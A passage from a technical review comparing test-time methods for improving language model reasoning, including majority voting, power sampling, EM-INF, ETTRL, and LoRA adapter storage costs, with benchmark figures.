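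Training also reduces the benefit of voting. On MATH-500, a vote over 16 samples raised DeepSeek-Math-7B from 36.2% to 46.2%. After GRPO training, the model scored 49.2% with or without the vote. Ji and colleagues found that 83.3% of a GRPO-trained model's answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their sampler. But Zuo and colleagues found that voting still helped after TTRL, so training does not always remove the whole benefit.

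### Whether power sampling works for the stated reason

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers never get close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. Metropolis–Hastings accepts almost any change that makes the response more probable. In Ji and colleagues' method, the probabilities of long continuations differ so much that the single best one determines the outcome.

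A similar problem appeared in *Power-SMC* (2026), which grows many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces unlikely ones with copies of likelier ones. It is up to 17.6 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings, but in one run that began with 64 partial responses, the final responses had only six distinct beginnings.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, which generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH-500 it scored within a point of *Power-SMC* on all three models tested, although it did worse on GPQA. Most of the benefit on mathematics therefore seems to come from selecting probable responses.

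They also trained an adapter to match the power distribution directly, so sampling and training can be compared on the same target. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained version scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, while *Power-SMC* scored 76.9% and 35.8%. With the base version of the model, training collapsed into very short responses. Sequence probability is biased towards short responses, and a method that matches the power distribution more exactly inherits that bias. The cruder samplers avoid it because they match the distribution less accurately.

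### Lowering entropy as the model writes

EM-INF, the companion method to EM-RL, adjusts the logits (the raw scores a model turns into token probabilities) at each step to lower the entropy of the next token's distribution, then discards the adjustment. It needs only one response and no rule for comparing answers.

Agarwal and colleagues report that, with EM-INF, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, using a third of the compute of voting or repeated revision. EM-INF helped most on difficult tasks where the model was uncertain. The GPT-4o result compares EM-INF with another company's model, and the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments used models with seven billion weights, so the result does not show how much of training's benefit EM-INF can replace. Like low temperature, EM-INF sharpens the model's predictions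 one token at a time, so it could also strengthen the preference for guessing in the example above.

### Cheaper rollouts

Later versions of TTRL try to reduce the compute needed for sampling. *ETTRL* lets responses share text. The model first writes 12 complete responses. The program then finds the two positions in each where the model was most uncertain, and the model writes two new endings from each position. This gives 12 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 60 responses. If the branching points are evenly spread, an ending is half a response long on average, so this takes 60% of the tokens needed to write 60 responses separately.

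Liu and colleagues calculated that figure from a formula, and they acknowledge that the saving in actual time is smaller. Graphics processors are most efficient when all the responses run side by side, but the new endings have to wait for the first responses. The saving also applies only to sampling. If the program still trains on 32 full responses, total operations fall by about 18%, which lowers the break-even point on AIME from 6,100 questions to about 5,000.

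Accuracy changed in both directions:

| Model | AIME 2024, TTRL → *ETTRL* | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 21.0 | 48.9 → 50.8 | 73.0 → 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 → 9.2 | 40.7 → 41.7 | 72.2 → 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.0 → 16.9 | 32.3 → 35.4 | 63.7 → 59.5 |

The TTRL scores for the first and third models match the original paper's to the decimal, so they probably don't come from new runs. Branching also introduces a risk that the responses in the vote will be less varied than their number suggests. *ECHO* (2026) reports that uncertain positions tend to cluster, so a few rollouts can use up most of the branches.

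*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to power sampling. Its program rewrites text only around tokens the model is uncertain about.

### Waiting time and storage

Someone who needs one answer soon is usually better off sampling many answers and taking a vote. With enough processors, 64 samples can run in parallel and take about as long as the slowest one. TTRL's 80 passes have to run one after another, because each vote depends on the previous update. If a pass took two minutes, the final answer would take 2 hours and 40 minutes.

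Adapted weights also take up space. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights fills 14 gigabytes, so separate copies for 1,000 users would fill 14 terabytes. LoRA adapters are much smaller. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 32 stores two thin matrices with 262,144 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. At that ratio, 1,000 adapters would take about 220 gigabytes, and all the users could share one copy of the original model.

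Adapters also reduce the memory needed for training, because the optimiser stores extra numbers only for the weights it changes. Talwar and colleagues trained their rank-32 adapters on a single H200 processor, while Zuo and colleagues updated full models on eight A100s. Smaller adapters do not reduce the number of rollouts, however. If each user had a separate adapter, trained for as long as TTRL's run on AIME, it would still have to answer thousands of that user's questions before it saved as much computation as its training used.
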